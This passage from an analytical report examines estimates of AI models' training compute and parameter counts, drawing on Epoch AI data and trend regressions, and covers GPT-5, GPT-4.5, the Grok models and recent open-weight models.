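With a and b both equal to 2, f is e^(0.693 × √2), or about 2.7. If the two input ranges are 90% ranges, the result is also a 90% range, which puts GPT-5's pretraining compute between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the errors tend to move together, the formula needs another term, 2ρ × ln a × ln b, where ρ is the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation between two errors of a factor of 2 | Combined factor |
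|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 4.0 |

Errors in the parameter count and token count are negatively correlated when the estimator knows roughly how much compute the developer had. A larger model must then have been trained on fewer tokens, so the two errors partly cancel. Positive correlations are more common, because estimators often infer several inputs from the same assumption.

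In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP each. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed outside estimates, revised an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Opus 4 series.

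| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Implied tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 78 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 27 trillion | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov had no separate evidence for the number of tokens, and assumed that Anthropic chose it in proportion to the model's size. Under that assumption, 6ND becomes 6 × (ratio of tokens to parameters) × N², so a twofold error in the parameter count alone causes a fourfold error in compute. Here, the smaller parameter count and the lower ratio each roughly halve the estimate, which together produce the fourfold reduction.

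The parameter estimate in turn depended on how efficiently Anthropic serves the model. Nesov had assumed Anthropic's chips reached 60–70% of their peak performance, and lowered this to perhaps 40% after the disclosure. That one wrong guess had affected his estimates of the model's size and training tokens, and through both, his estimate of its compute. McCandlish's statement covers "most" of the models, so larger ones such as Mythos and Fable may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

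A similar problem arises when one model's estimate depends on another's. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP using Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI instead entered 1.0 × 10²⁵, the reported compute of the earlier Inflection-2, because the newer model scored higher. If the leaks about GPT-4 were wrong, the 8.4 × 10²⁴ figure would be wrong by the same factor. The increase to 1.0 × 10²⁵ depends on the assumption that a better model needs at least as much compute, and GPT-5 has made that assumption harder to defend.

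### Adding reinforcement learning

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, including roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, or about two-thirds of the pretraining compute. That share is the hardest part of the estimate to check. For OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, such as o1, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts post-training at about 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch. Kourabi and Patel argue that OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily than Google did, which makes a high share for GPT-5 plausible.

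With pretraining fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ if reinforcement learning used 5% as much compute as pretraining, and 9 × 10²⁵ if it used 200% as much. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the total a great deal, but removing it entirely would lower the total by only 40%.

Because the total is now partly a sum, the formula for products is not enough by itself. Uncertainty in such totals is usually estimated with Monte Carlo simulation, which Epoch AI uses to carry uncertainty about utilization and chip prices through its cost estimates. The simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results is the published range.

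Suppose the reinforcement learning share could be a factor of five above or below two-thirds, and each of the two pretraining inputs is uncertain by a factor of two, as before. If the three uncertainties are independent, the 90% range for GPT-5 is about 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The uncertainty about reinforcement learning makes the range extend further above the central figure than below it.

Kourabi and Patel also write that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, GPT-5's pretraining compute would be GPT-4o's plus any later pretraining. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵ on a logarithmic scale. Adding 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning gives 4.2 × 10²⁵, close to the existing total.

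The recall tests are weak evidence against a shared base model. Li's formula gives GPT-5 about five times as many parameters as GPT-4o, but estimates for two models of equal size could differ by up to roughly that much within their 90% bands. Reasoning may also have raised GPT-5's score.

### The comparison with GPT-4.5

Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, which would make it the first main GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining if it had continued the earlier pattern. That is more than thirty times Epoch AI's median estimate, so extending the trend would have given a figure that was far too high.

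The evidence for GPT-4.5's training compute comes from hardware. To estimate the model's cost, Epoch AI used ranges for the number of chips and the length of the run, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Multiplying those ranges by the H100's peak 16-bit throughput and the usual range for utilization gives a range for compute.

| | Low | Middle | High |
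|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.1 × 10²⁶ |

The middle column uses geometric means, which are halfway between the low and high values on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's low and high values are 10th and 90th percentiles, so the three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. If the inputs are independent and the utilization range is also an 80% range, the total has a 90% range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of about 2.2 either way. This range assumes OpenAI trained the model at the Arizona site. If it didn't, the estimates of chips and days could both be wrong.

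If we take these ranges for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 at face value, there is about a 95% chance that GPT-5 used less compute. The ranges overlap, but GPT-5 could have used more only if its compute was near the top of its range and GPT-4.5's was near the bottom. When two estimates share an assumption, their ratio can be more reliable than either estimate. For example, if an estimator calculated both models' compute from H100-hours and assumed the same wrong utilization, the error would cancel in the ratio. Little of the error cancels here, because one estimate is based on operations and the other on hardware.

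Epoch AI has published conflicting estimates of the size of GPT-4.5's training run. The September 2025 article uses an illustrative pretraining cost of around $200 million, which would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 39% utilization. A footnote gives an expected cost slightly below the $500 million for Grok 4, which fits better with the hardware calculation's $370 million. An older entry in Epoch AI's list of large models gives only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, imputed from benchmark scores.

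The imputed figure, which would put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 nearly level in training compute, deserves little weight. The largest model in the published accuracy test used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so any estimate for GPT-4.5 extends the curve beyond the tested range. The method also cannot distinguish a small training run from a large one that produced disappointing scores.

The conclusion applies only to the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that, counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than it did for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

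### Averaging two methods

When two methods give different figures for the same model, a geometric mean is better than an ordinary average, which gives too much influence to the larger figure. Epoch AI's entry for Llama 3 70B uses a geometric mean. Counting operations gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while Meta's 6.4 million chip-hours and an assumed utilization of 43% give 9.8 × 10²⁴. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 7.9 × 10²⁴.

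This gives both methods equal weight, which seems too much for the second. Meta published the parameters and tokens, whereas Epoch AI had to guess the utilization. If the operation count based on parameters and tokens is right, the chips achieved about 28% of their peak over the reported hours. Epoch AI uses 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations as the true figure when it tests its benchmark method.

A better average weights the logarithm of each estimate by 1 ÷ (ln f)², where f is that estimate's error factor at the same level of confidence. For GPT-4.5, the hardware figure of 2.6 × 10²⁶ has an error factor of about 2.2. If the imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ is assigned a factor of 5, it gets less than a fifth of the weight, and the combined estimate is about 2.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Equal weights would give 1.3 × 10²⁶.

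The weights are right only if the estimates are independent and cover the same stages of training. Two websites that repeat the same leak count as one source, and a pretraining figure should not be averaged with one that includes reinforcement learning.

### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI's confidence grades have represented 90% intervals since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*. The table shows the interval for each grade around an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

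| Grade | Error either way | Typical evidence | Interval around 5 × 10²⁵ (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | Developer's figures, or one fairly safe assumption such as utilization | 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 10 times | Missing details that could change the result severalfold | 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 times | Plausible ranges for undisclosed hardware and training time | 1.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ |

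Even if Epoch AI grades every model correctly, about one in ten true values should fall outside its interval. That would be about 140 of the roughly 1,400 models with training compute figures.

The range calculated above for GPT-5 is slightly too wide for "confident", so "likely" would be the right grade. A grade can also hide information that a range would show. Epoch AI grades GPT-4 as "speculative", but in the data for its GPQA Diamond chart it gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is narrow enough for "confident". This may be partly because the grade reflects the least certain figure in the entry, which need not be compute.

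### What to publish with an estimate

A published estimate should include enough detail for someone else to correct it when new information appears. The table shows the detail this would require for GPT-5.

| What to state | Example for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Stages counted | Pretraining and reinforcement learning in the final run, without experiments or the training of other models that supplied data |
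| Inputs | 100 billion active parameters, 50 trillion tokens, and reinforcement learning equal to two-thirds of pretraining |
| Source of each input | Epoch AI's estimates for the parameters and the compute in each stage; the token count follows from its pretraining median |
| Range | 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 90%, if the errors are independent |
| What would change it | A disclosed token count, the amount of reinforcement learning, or confirmation that GPT-4o was the base model |

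The choice of which training stages to count can affect the total more than any other uncertainty. Epoch AI asks whether, if a developer uses a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. If OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, counting GPT-4.5's training would raise GPT-5's total from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, putting it above GPT-4.5's total instead of below it.

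## Testing whether parameter counts have flattened

The claim that parameter counts have flattened could mean that the largest reported count has stopped rising, that the largest models have stopped growing, or that their active parameter counts have stopped growing. Published counts are enough to test the first claim. Testing the other two also depends on leaks, company statements and outsiders' estimates based on a model's price, speed and knowledge.

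### The largest reported count

Stanford HAI's AI Index claims that growth in reported parameter counts has flattened since 2022, though it qualifies this more in the body of the chapter than in the highlights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which produced 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025, no longer publish the sizes of their most resource-intensive models. These missing data probably make growth look slower than it was.

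The AI Index used a copy of Epoch AI's database from 12 February 2026, when the largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had about 1 trillion parameters. In its July announcement of Kimi K3, Kimi wrote that its models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. For most of that time, the largest had about 1 trillion parameters.

The limit then rose quickly. The table shows DeepSeek-V3 and the largest open-weight models of 2026.

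| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% |

The active parameter count for Kimi K3 comes from *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), which took it from the released model. For Qwen3.8, TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026) gives the total count, and Tencent Tech's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同* gives the active count. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, according to 快科技's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026).

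The parameter count of the largest open-weight model grew about fourfold in the 19 months from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3, or by a factor of 2.5 per year. That is slightly faster than the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was a factor of about 2.3 per year if the leaked size of GPT-4 is right.

Even in February, "near 1 trillion" depended on which reports one accepted. The AI Index notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, has nearly 90 times fewer than Grok 4, which implies that Grok 4 has almost 2.9 trillion. That is close to the 3 trillion implied by Elon Musk's remarks to investors. One trillion is therefore the size around which the largest documented models clustered, but at least one model in the same chapter was about three times that size.

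Excluding remarks by executives, the largest reported parameter count was roughly flat from 2023 until early 2026. It has since risen because developers have published the weights of three larger models.

### Omdia's 5% a year

In its spring 2026 analysis, the market research firm Omdia reached a similar conclusion to Stanford HAI. According to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*, Omdia found that frontier models' parameter counts had grown by around 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Growth of 5% a year for five years comes to about 28% in total.

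A growth rate measured from 2021 depends heavily on the starting model. Google released the Switch Transformer that January with about 1.6 trillion parameters, but it was an early mixture-of-experts model that sent each token to only one expert per layer. The largest dense models that year were much smaller. Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion.

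| Starting model | Parameters | Annual growth to DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Annual growth to Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 1.6 trillion | 0% | 11% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 28% | 42% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 50% | 65% |

Electronic Specifier does not name Omdia's starting models, but Omdia seems to have started from a large mixture-of-experts model. Growth of 5% a year from Megatron-Turing NLG would have brought the largest models to only about 660 billion parameters by spring 2026, and Kimi K2.5 already had about 1 trillion by then. The same growth from the Switch Transformer gives about 2.1 trillion, close to the largest models of that time. This inference assumes that Omdia tracked the largest model of each year, not an average over a group.

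The Switch Transformer is a poor baseline for judging how much developers have scaled up. It stored as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but used a much smaller fraction of them for each token. Omdia's 5% reasonably summarizes how much the record for total parameters has changed since 2021, but it is a poor measure of growth in models of comparable design.

The result depends as much on which models are included as on the starting date. Omdia also found that models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters were replacing those with about 100 million as the typical "small" model, an increase of 70 to 140 times. A trend line through models of all sizes could therefore rise steeply over a period when the largest models barely grew.

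### Which facts developers stop publishing

Disclosure has become patchy even among developers that release their models' weights. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation for 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 requirements on pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scheme for grading how much developers disclose. An AI model reviewed the documents first, and both researchers then checked every item.

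The disclosure score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between a release and the one before it in the same family, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. In total, later releases failed 38 requirements that their predecessors had met, and met 28 that their predecessors had failed.

| Subject | Requirements | Newly failed | Newly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 3 | 13 | 9 |
| Compute | 4 | 10 | 6 |
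| Everything else | 17 | 15 | 13 |

Compute and data processing make up seven of the 24 requirements but 23 of the 38 losses. DeepSeek shows the clearest steady decline, with its first three entries scoring 6 out of 24 and the next three scoring 5, 4 and 3. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored the same as OLMo 2, but the institute no longer gave enough detail on the final training run's compute.

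The standard is strict, and a report that gives chip-hours can still fail if it does not explain how the developer counted them. Only two of the 41 releases met the requirement on final training compute, but 37 stated the size of their training data, which is often enough for an outsider to estimate compute with 6ND.

The study does not directly show that developers have stopped publishing parameter counts, because model size is not among the 24 requirements and all the models in the sample are open. Developers can hardly hide the size of an open model, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights but did not say how many chips or training tokens it used, as Tencent Tech notes in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

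Outsiders can estimate a closed model's training compute more reliably than its parameter count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, appears on the AI Index's compute chart although Anthropic never published its parameter count. The compute and parameter trends that Stanford HAI contrasts therefore come partly from different models. Most of the largest recent parameter counts come from open models, many of them Chinese, while most of the highest compute estimates come from closed American models. This difference alone could account for some of the divergence.

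### How a series loses its largest models

A chart of the largest reported model can go flat even if every developer keeps scaling up. Suppose a leading company doubles the size of its largest model each year, and an open developer does the same two years behind. The leader stops publishing sizes after 2022.

| Year | Leader's largest model | Open developer's largest model | Largest size reported that year |
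|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 trillion | 0.25 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 2023 | 2 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| 2024 | 4 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 2025 | 8 trillion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion |

In this invented example, the largest reported size is no higher in 2024 than in 2022, although both developers' models have grown fourfold. It rises again only when the open developer's models exceed the last size the leader published. The flat period therefore lasts as long as the open developer's lag behind the leader, which is two years here.

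The published record since 2023 looks much like this, with a long stretch near 1 trillion parameters followed by rapid growth in 2026. But it would look the same if the leading developers had stopped scaling or made their models smaller. The missing data cannot show which of these happened, so Stanford HAI's caveat that the gaps probably hide growth needs support from other evidence.

Erdil estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which came out in 2024. If those estimates are roughly right, adding the missing models would not have raised the 2024 maximum. In 2025 and 2026, the missing models were probably larger than most of the published ones, so the caveat applies more to those years.

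### The true size of the largest models

The table combines published sizes with the best available evidence for undisclosed ones.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | Published |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Leak |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Price and speed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Price and speed |
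| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 2025 | 3 trillion | Musk's statement |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | about 2 trillion | Factual recall |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | about 4.7 trillion | Factual recall |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Published |

OpenAI's models grew about 1,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and about tenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Then the leading models shrank, mainly because demand for cheap, fast output rose sharply. Erdil found the same pattern among open models, whose sizes are known. At the end of 2024, the two open models that ranked highest on Artificial Analysis's quality index had 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, and both outperformed the original GPT-4.

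Sizes have since recovered. Compared with the leaked size of GPT-4, Musk's figure for Grok 3 and Grok 4 is much larger, and Kimi K3, whose size anyone can check, is more than 50% larger. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is higher still, but its 90% range allows anything from a 6% annual decline since GPT-4 to a doubling every year, so it adds little evidence by itself.

Some estimates for Anthropic's largest models are higher. *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, says the Financial Times cited industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos 5. This figure is better sourced than the 10 trillion figure that spread from a YouTube video, but it is still an estimate by unnamed outsiders, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

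Several developers plan models with trillions of parameters. According to 字母榜, DeepSeek is training a model with about 2 trillion parameters, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the next would have 8 trillion. ByteDance is pretraining one that may reach 10 trillion, and Alibaba has said its next generation will have 5 to 10 trillion. If these companies carry out their plans, reported counts will rise severalfold again.

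The largest models shrank after GPT-4 and have since grown past it, so their size has not stayed constant, although the evidence for the largest closed models remains weak. But growth has slowed considerably. If OpenAI's pace between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had continued, the largest models would now have more than 40 trillion parameters, about four times the largest size any of these companies has announced.

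### Musk's figures for Grok

Musk regularly gives parameter counts for his company's Grok models, making them the best documented of the closed American series. The counts do not rise steadily from one version to the next.

| Model | Total parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Released in 2025 |
| v8-small | about 500 billion | In use in June 2026 |
| V9-Medium, the base of Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Finished training by June 2026 |
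| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | Close to finishing initial training in July 2026 |
| Two larger models | 6 trillion and 10 trillion | In training in April 2026 |

Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports the sizes of v8-small and V9-Medium. If Musk's numbers are all correct, v8-small, the production model of June 2026, was a sixth the size of Grok 4, and V9-Medium, which followed it, was half the size of Grok 4. Anyone who knew only the sizes of Grok 4 and v8-small would have concluded that the company was scaling down, but it was already training models two to three times the size of Grok 4.

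In July, Musk said that the 2-trillion-parameter model would finish its initial training the following week, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). He said it would be better than the 1.5-trillion model in every respect and almost as fast. The company has since begun testing Grok 4.8, so the run probably finished, but that does not confirm the model's size.

The 6-trillion and 10-trillion figures are planned sizes. Musk announced in April that the company's Colossus 2 data centre was training seven models at once, including one of each size, but did not say which would become Grok 5. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) notes that the company originally planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, and that in December it was still unreleased, with no official figure for its final size, active parameters or training compute. A developer can also abandon a large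 model during training or use it only to train smaller ones, so an announced size is weaker evidence than the size of a released model.

All the Grok figures also depend on Musk's public statements. However, Li's central estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, so the conclusion that at least one American developer has returned to that scale does not depend entirely on his statements.

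### Erdil's two forecasts

When Erdil described the shrinking models in December 2024, he did not expect the decline to last. He made two forecasts:

- With about 80% probability, most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.
- With about 60% probability, frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

Erdil named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples of the next generation, which he expected in the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models, so the 80% forecast cannot be scored with certainty. Taken at face value, Li's revised estimates and error range imply about a 56% chance that GPT-5 exceeds 1.8 trillion parameters, and about a 14% chance for Claude Opus 4.1, the nearest Claude 4 model with an estimate.

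The score then depends on which models count. If the generation consists of those two, "most" has to mean both, and the chance that both exceed GPT-4 is about 8%, assuming the errors are independent. If Grok 3 also counts and has 3 trillion parameters, only one of the other two has to exceed GPT-4, and the chance rises to about 62%. Refusals may have lowered the estimate for Opus, which would make both percentages too low. Both percentages would be too high if OpenAI built GPT-5 on GPT-4o, as Kourabi and Patel report, and GPT-4o was as small as Erdil thought.

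The forecast is therefore unresolved, and 80% confidence looks too high. Erdil's looser expectation in the same article, that the new models would "return to or slightly exceed" GPT-4's size, has held up better. GPT-5 and Grok 3 probably fit it, but Opus 4.1 may be only about half GPT-4's size.

The 60% forecast runs until 2028. A tenfold increase from Grok 3, released in February 2025, would mean a model with 30 trillion parameters by February 2028. A tenfold increase from the central estimate for GPT-5 would mean 20 trillion by August 2028. The largest models developers have announced, none of which they have released, have 10 trillion parameters, which is 3.3 times Grok 3's count and 5 times the GPT-5 estimate.

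Model sizes must grow by a factor of 2.15 a year to increase tenfold in three years. The largest open-weight models have grown faster than that since DeepSeek-V3, but they started well below the leading closed models and have been catching up. The forecast would fail only if a developer built a model two or three times the size of a 10-trillion-parameter model within about 20 months. That is possible, but Erdil's forecast is on course to be right, and a probability somewhat above 60% now seems reasonable.

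### Active parameters

A model's total parameters can rise without any change in the number that process each token. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example from South Korea's government-backed programme to develop its own AI models. Increasing the number of experts from 192 in the previous model to 256 in A.X K2 raised the total to 688 billion parameters, but each token still used 33 billion.

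Among models with published figures, the largest active parameter count has fallen since 2022. The highest counts were in dense models, with 530 billion parameters in Megatron-Turing NLG in 2021 and 540 billion in Google's PaLM in 2022. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion in 2024. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model of 2026, has 104 billion active parameters, less than a fifth of PaLM's count.

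The recent trend is upward again. DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters in December 2024, and the active count for the largest open-weight model has nearly tripled since then. Total parameters grew faster, fourfold over the same period, because Kimi K3 uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token.

The evidence for closed models is too poor to establish a trend. According to leaks, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which would imply about 270 billion active parameters given its estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o would have had around 35 billion if it was an eighth of GPT-4's size and the same share of its parameters was active. Epoch AI assumed about 100 billion for GPT-5, while Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series is 450 billion. If these figures are right, OpenAI's active parameter counts fell and then partly recovered, and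 Anthropic's may have exceeded GPT-4's.

The claim that active parameter counts are flat is wrong for published models, where they fell sharply and then began to rise. It is untested for closed models. The planned models might not set a new record for active parameters. A model with 8 trillion total parameters and Kimi K3's active share would use about 300 billion per token, well below PaLM's 540 billion.

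## Testing whether training compute is still rising

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: fourfold to sixfold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, it has doubled every 5.2 months and grown roughly 10,000-fold in total.

The long-run rise in training compute is well supported. Whether the pace held through 2026 is much less certain, because the figures for the largest recent models are outside estimates. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, released a year earlier.

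### How Epoch AI fits the trend

Epoch AI selects each language model that ranked among the top five by training compute on its release date. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

log₁₀ C = a + b × (release date in years)

Compute grows by a factor of 10ᵇ each year, where b is the slope, so a slope of 0.7 means fivefold growth. Epoch AI calculates the interval with a bootstrap. It draws a new sample of the same size from the list of models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. It does this hundreds of times and takes the middle 90% of the slopes as the interval.

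A bootstrap shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. It does not account for errors that most of the estimates share, and Epoch AI notes that its regressions assume the compute figures are unbiased. If outsiders tend to overestimate the training compute of closed models, the true growth rate could be below the whole bootstrap interval.

The result is easy to reproduce from Epoch AI's table of notable models up to September 2025. The table contains 42 language models released in 2020 or later that ranked in the top five at release. In a regression on those models, training compute grows by a factor of 4.8 per year.

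The top-five rule also makes the trend slow to show a slowdown, because a developer that trains a smaller model tends to drop out of the sample instead of pulling the line down. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only ties with the fifth-largest model in the table at the time. If every developer stopped scaling up, the fit would soon get no new points and would keep showing nearly fivefold growth.

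### How the definition of "frontier" changes the rate

In 2024, Epoch AI recommended summarizing the trend as four to five times a year, after measuring it in several ways.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 times | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Top ten, all fields | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
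| Top ten, all fields, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Top ten, all fields, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The highest growth rate, 9.5 times a year, mostly reflects language models catching up. They started with far less training compute than the largest systems in other fields and reached the same level around the time of GPT-3, after which their growth slowed to about five times a year. The current headline figure starts in 2020, so it leaves out most of the catch-up period.

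Including two Go-playing systems from 2017 lowers the growth rate since 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3. They used so much compute for their time that they raise the start of the trend line and make it less steep. Epoch AI had reason to exclude them, since most of their compute went into simulated games. But such a large change from two models is a reason for caution about the recent trend, which also depends on a handful of very large runs.

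In the second row, a little more than two years of data were consistent with growth of anywhere from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year. A regression can therefore detect a change in the growth rate only if the change is large or lasts several years.

### The models behind the recent trend

Only four models entered the top five between January and September 2025. The table shows them with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest earlier model with full documentation. Epoch AI's table gives no confidence grades for individual models, so the last column of this table describes the evidence instead.

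| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Meta published the total |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, supported by hardware ranges |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (preview) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Meta's preview |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate |

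GPT-4.5's training compute estimate fits Epoch AI's "speculative" grade, because it is based on partial information about hardware, and the estimate imputed from the model's benchmark scores is less than a third as large.

Data-centre records offer a rough check on the compute figures for the two Grok models. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, xAI's Memphis data centre, to September 2024. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would take 102 days to perform Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model came out 168 days after that September date. By then the site had doubled in size. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken 73 days on the larger cluster, which xAI had for 142 days before the model's release.

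Both estimates are therefore feasible, but the same records are also consistent with figures twice as high or a fraction as large. When Transformer examined the question in 2025, outside estimates for the company's largest run ranged from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which is too wide a range for a "confident" grade.

Refitting the line shows how much depends on these estimates.

| Top-five models included | Growth per year since 2020 | Growth per year since 2023 |
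|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 4.8 times | 5.6 times |
| Without Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 4.5 times | 3.8 times |
| Without Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 | 4.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Without any closed model from GPT-3.5 onwards | 4.1 times | Too few models |

The trend since 2020 hardly changes. It covers more than five years and includes many models whose developers published their size and training data, so no three points can change it much.

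The trend since 2023 depends much more on a few models. Removing three of them cuts estimated growth from 5.6 to 3.0 times a year. The ordinary 90% regression intervals overlap (3.5 to 8.9 with the three models and 1.7 to 5.0 without them), so it is impossible to tell from these data whether growth has sped up or slowed since GPT-4.

The last row supports the earlier rise in training compute but says little about the current trend, because the only models it keeps from after 2022 are Falcon-180B, Nemotron-4 340B, Llama 3.1 405B and the Behemoth preview. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best-documented large model of 2026, does not extend the rise either, since it used about a quarter as much pretraining compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Published inputs are enough to confirm that training compute rose steeply until mid-2024, but almost everything since then has to be estimated.

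### The case for a slowdown

The strongest evidence of a pause is that OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

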